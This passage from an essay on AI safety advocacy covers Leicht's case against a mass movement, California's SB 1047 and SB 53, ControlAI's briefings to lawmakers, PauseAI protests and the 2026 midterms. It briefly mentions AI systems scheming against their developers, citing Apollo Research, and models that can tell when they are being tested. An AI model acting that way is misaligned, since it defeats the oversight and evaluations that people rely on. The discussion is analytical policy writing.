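A third group wants advocates to divide the work, as ACT UP did. AIDS Foundation Chicago's *How to Fight and Win* says that ACT UP's Chicago chapter looked enormous at demonstrations but was run by a few dozen people, who combined policy work, art and direct action. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab recommends a similar mix to AI campaigners. She told Transformer that it works for the climate movement because groups with very different methods all want to slow global warming. AI campaigners, who include striking screenwriters, neighbors of a data center and researchers who fear extinction, don't yet share such a goal.

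### Leicht's case against a popular movement

In September 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would do AI safety more harm than good. His first reason is that useful policies keep changing as the technology does. A movement that had organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable. People who join for a specific demand often see a change of demand as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction from AI is falling.

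Leicht also expects other causes to take the movement over. Most people who distrust AI care more about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and politicians could satisfy them with laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk. He also argues that if donors build a movement, opponents can dismiss even genuine public concern as manufactured, and that the public may blame respectable experts for what protesters do, especially if the same donors fund both. He would rather have several narrow groups, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

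ACT UP's history partly supports his view about changing demands. In about eighteen months, its members went from wanting to abolish double-blind studies to proposing better controlled trials, so a movement can revise its demands if it keeps teaching its members. But when TAG asked the FDA to slow down over saquinavir, more than fifty organizations united against it.

One of Leicht's examples counts against him. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. He credits genuine public opposition, which reached them through people such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, neither a technical expert. This was a big win for public pressure, but blocking a proposal is easier than writing one, because Bannon's followers and AI safety researchers could both oppose the ban without agreeing on what the states should do.

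Alex McCoy, who organizes on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, replied in Transformer's article that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that organize will shape the result. The article also cites a poll in which extinction came last among the public's worries about AI, and suggests that extinction risk may need other causes to get onto the agenda. This doesn't fully answer Leicht, because experts had already got catastrophic risk into serious legislation while the public ranked it low, and a coalition could still bargain it away.

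Rogers thinks technical people underestimate what the public can understand, and says some are "very rude and dismissive, frankly". Leicht admits there is a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that he has no solution.

Evidence is mixed on whether radical activists hurt the rest of their movement. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety dropped Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum, and PauseAI condemned the attack. But Rogers points to Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks annoyed the public but drew attention to home insulation. More moderate groups later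 won policy changes.

### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's Senate Bill 1047 failed even though it had a sponsor with technical expertise, which suggests that advocates don't lose mainly because they know too little. State senator Scott Wiener, a lawyer, wrote the bill, but one of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which a machine learning researcher directs. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, publish safety plans, hire outside auditors every year, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Several leading AI companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

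Expert support didn't settle the matter, because experts with equally strong credentials disagreed. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared computer science's highest prize for research that modern AI depends on, but Hinton and Bengio supported the bill while LeCun opposed it.

Newsom objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He had a point, and an advocate would have needed some technical knowledge to discuss it. A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations needed to train a language model is:

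calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, roughly a third of the bill's limit. Its developer could then make it much more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers, without adding to the training calculations. An advocate who understood the limit, rather than just memorizing it, could have answered Newsom by defending it as an easy first filter and suggesting a way to update it.

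A better answer probably wouldn't have saved the bill, though. In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which still uses the figure of 10²⁶. The bigger change was that SB 53 dropped the yearly outside audits and the shutdown requirement. Between the two bills, Newsom had chosen a group of academics to advise him, and their advice shaped SB 53. The group included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047.

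Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, has a master's degree in computer science. After the legislature passed the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul moved to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and Transformer used the word "guts" in a December 2025 headline to describe what she did to it. The final law still gives developers much less time to report incidents than California's does. Bores understood the subject better than most legislators do, but he could not decide what the governor would sign.

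### How ControlAI briefs legislators

ControlAI's advisers lack technical credentials, so they rely on other people's. One of them, Leticia García Martínez, briefed more than 70 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and May 2025. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that she lacks the "perceived credibility" to convince lawmakers on her own that AI could cause human extinction. If she opens with that claim, they ask her to prove it. So she shows them a 2023 statement that calls reducing the risk "a global priority" and lets them read the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it. Then she explains why those people are worried.

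About a third of the lawmakers she met publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, although people had told the organization that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how much the signatures contributed, because lawmakers who accept a briefing may already be interested, and nobody gave similar lawmakers the same briefing without the signatures.

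Her audience also knew little about AI. She estimates that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. She found that dense technical arguments could backfire, because lawmakers forgot them and then couldn't explain their position to anyone else. Some objections weren't technical. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous, and she suggests asking in reply whether boards always work perfectly.

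She still needs to know some of the science. Lawmakers sometimes assume that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. She explains that it would only have to work out that their plan doesn't serve its goals, and she points to experiments by Apollo Research, a safety lab. When lawmakers suspect company heads of exaggerating the danger to attract investors, she says that scientists with nothing to sell have given the same warning, and that some employees gave up valuable shares to speak out. An afternoon's reading might be enough for either answer, though a lawmaker who had also met LeCun would be harder to satisfy.

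ControlAI has since taken the same approach to Washington. It says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025 and helped people send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. It does not say how many of those members now support its proposed worldwide ban on developing superintelligence.

Psychologists have tested whether a speaker's reputation changes minds, though rarely on legislators. In an experiment reported in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to sources they either trusted or distrusted. The trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but the advantage had disappeared four weeks later. Students reading articles are a poor stand-in for a member of Parliament in a meeting. Still, if the influence of famous signatures fades in the same way, García Martínez is right to spend most of a briefing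 on arguments that lawmakers can remember and repeat.

AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* suggests that advocates can lose the public's trust in their expertise by overstating or understating their case, but not by giving a number and saying how uncertain it is. Even following that advice requires knowing which numbers are uncertain.

### Protests and resignations

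PauseAI's protests have been small. Holly Elmore, who leads its American group, has said this is because people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If she is right, a movement that recruits only well-informed people will stay small. ACT UP drew a much larger crowd to the FDA and taught people the issues beforehand. A March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office, where Elmore spoke, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Transformer suggests that it is hard to rally people around hedged demands, such as asking each company to pause if all the others do.

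PauseAI's most visible success relied on reading documents. In August 2025 its British branch organized a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of releasing a new model without the safety information the company had promised. Leicht cites the campaign's national headlines as a sign that the movement was growing. Someone could make this complaint without understanding how the model worked, by finding the promise and comparing it with what Google had published and when.

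AI companies may pay more attention to their own employees. *NPR Reports AI Safety Debate Becomes Political Flashpoint Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) summarizes what happened after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused the biggest AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Other employees agreed with him, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI soon endorsed calls for a slowdown. We can't tell from the timing how much he influenced them, and endorsing a slowdown is easier than slowing down. Some years earlier, Google gave up a Pentagon project on AI and drones after its workers protested.

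AI developers need skilled researchers much as the ACTG needed patients, so employees have leverage that most outside campaigners lack. But the employees' expertise didn't persuade everyone in government. President Trump called warnings of extinction a "HOAX", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said safety was the companies' job rather than Congress's.

### The November 2026 midterms

By November, campaigners had evidence on whether voters would support candidates who wanted to regulate AI. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by political groups focused on AI at $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups that wanted stronger rules.

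| Group | Position and main backers | General election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation; technology investors and OpenAI's president | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Binding safety rules; Anthropic | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Against the AI industry's political power; Democratic campaigners | All six candidates it opposed lost |
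| Guardrails Alliance | Against the AI industry's political power; AI workers and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and most of the candidates who lost to these campaigns were Republicans, so the campaigns' impressive results may partly reflect the national swing. Public First's record is the most useful evidence because it backed candidates of both parties. If its message on AI had decided many races, its Republicans should have done better. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also doubts that AI decided many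 votes outside local contests.

Those local contests are better evidence of what voters thought, because the ballot question was only about data centers. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a count of more than 130 races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. None of this required anyone to understand alignment. People who work in AI gave some of the money, and one of the two leaders of Tomorrow Together had worked on Kamala Harris's presidential campaign.

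It also looks much like the takeover Leicht predicted. ControlAI, for example, refuses to support halts on data center construction because they don't address the risk from superintelligence. Leicht's worry about donors has held up less well so far. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and the group's Democrats won anyway.

A candidate's expertise didn't guarantee votes either. Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan on a message that Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* called "tech-savvy." Public First spent about $15 million to support him in the June primary, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters hadn't rejected his position. Wiener, the lawyer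 who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat in San Francisco.

### Drafting a rule and changing a test

Winning the election didn't settle what the rules should be. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different kinds of Democrats won and that they agree on little about AI policy. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 requiring developers to test their most powerful models and get them approved. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, Haven (2026) warns that both parties have a history of yielding to the technology industry's money and to its claims that regulation would hurt the economy and national security. Even Leicht thought this was the time to act, having advised people in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* to prepare for the months right after the midterms.

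Technical knowledge matters more at this stage. Suppose a bill requires developers to test a model before releasing it. A company could then keep its most dangerous model for its own staff and never test it. Leicht warns that confining models to internal use can be counterproductive, though voters might count it as a victory because the public would be safe from the model. Someone on the advocates' side has to notice that the word "release" leaves out internal use and propose wording that covers it. They would also have to ask who runs the tests, what result counts as failing, and whether the model can tell that it is being tested.

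A movement needs only a few people who can learn the science, and they needn't be the ones who win elections. Gage describes one faction, the "Pragmatists", that shapes the text of bills and put no money into the midterms. But if the drafters lack public support, a governor or a company can remove their best clauses, as happened to the audits in SB 1047. The campaigners who provide that support also need to understand enough to tell whether their experts have traded away something important.

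Researchers at AI companies are harder to persuade than legislators, and none of these campaigns has clearly changed how a company tests its models. García Martínez can show a member of Parliament a list of famous signatories, but a researcher at Anthropic already knows who signed. If an advocate proposes a new test, the researcher will want to know what it would catch that existing tests miss, and whether a model could tell it was being tested. David Byar and Susan Ellenberg asked AIDS activists similar questions, which Rebecca Smith and Jim Eigo had to answer themselves.
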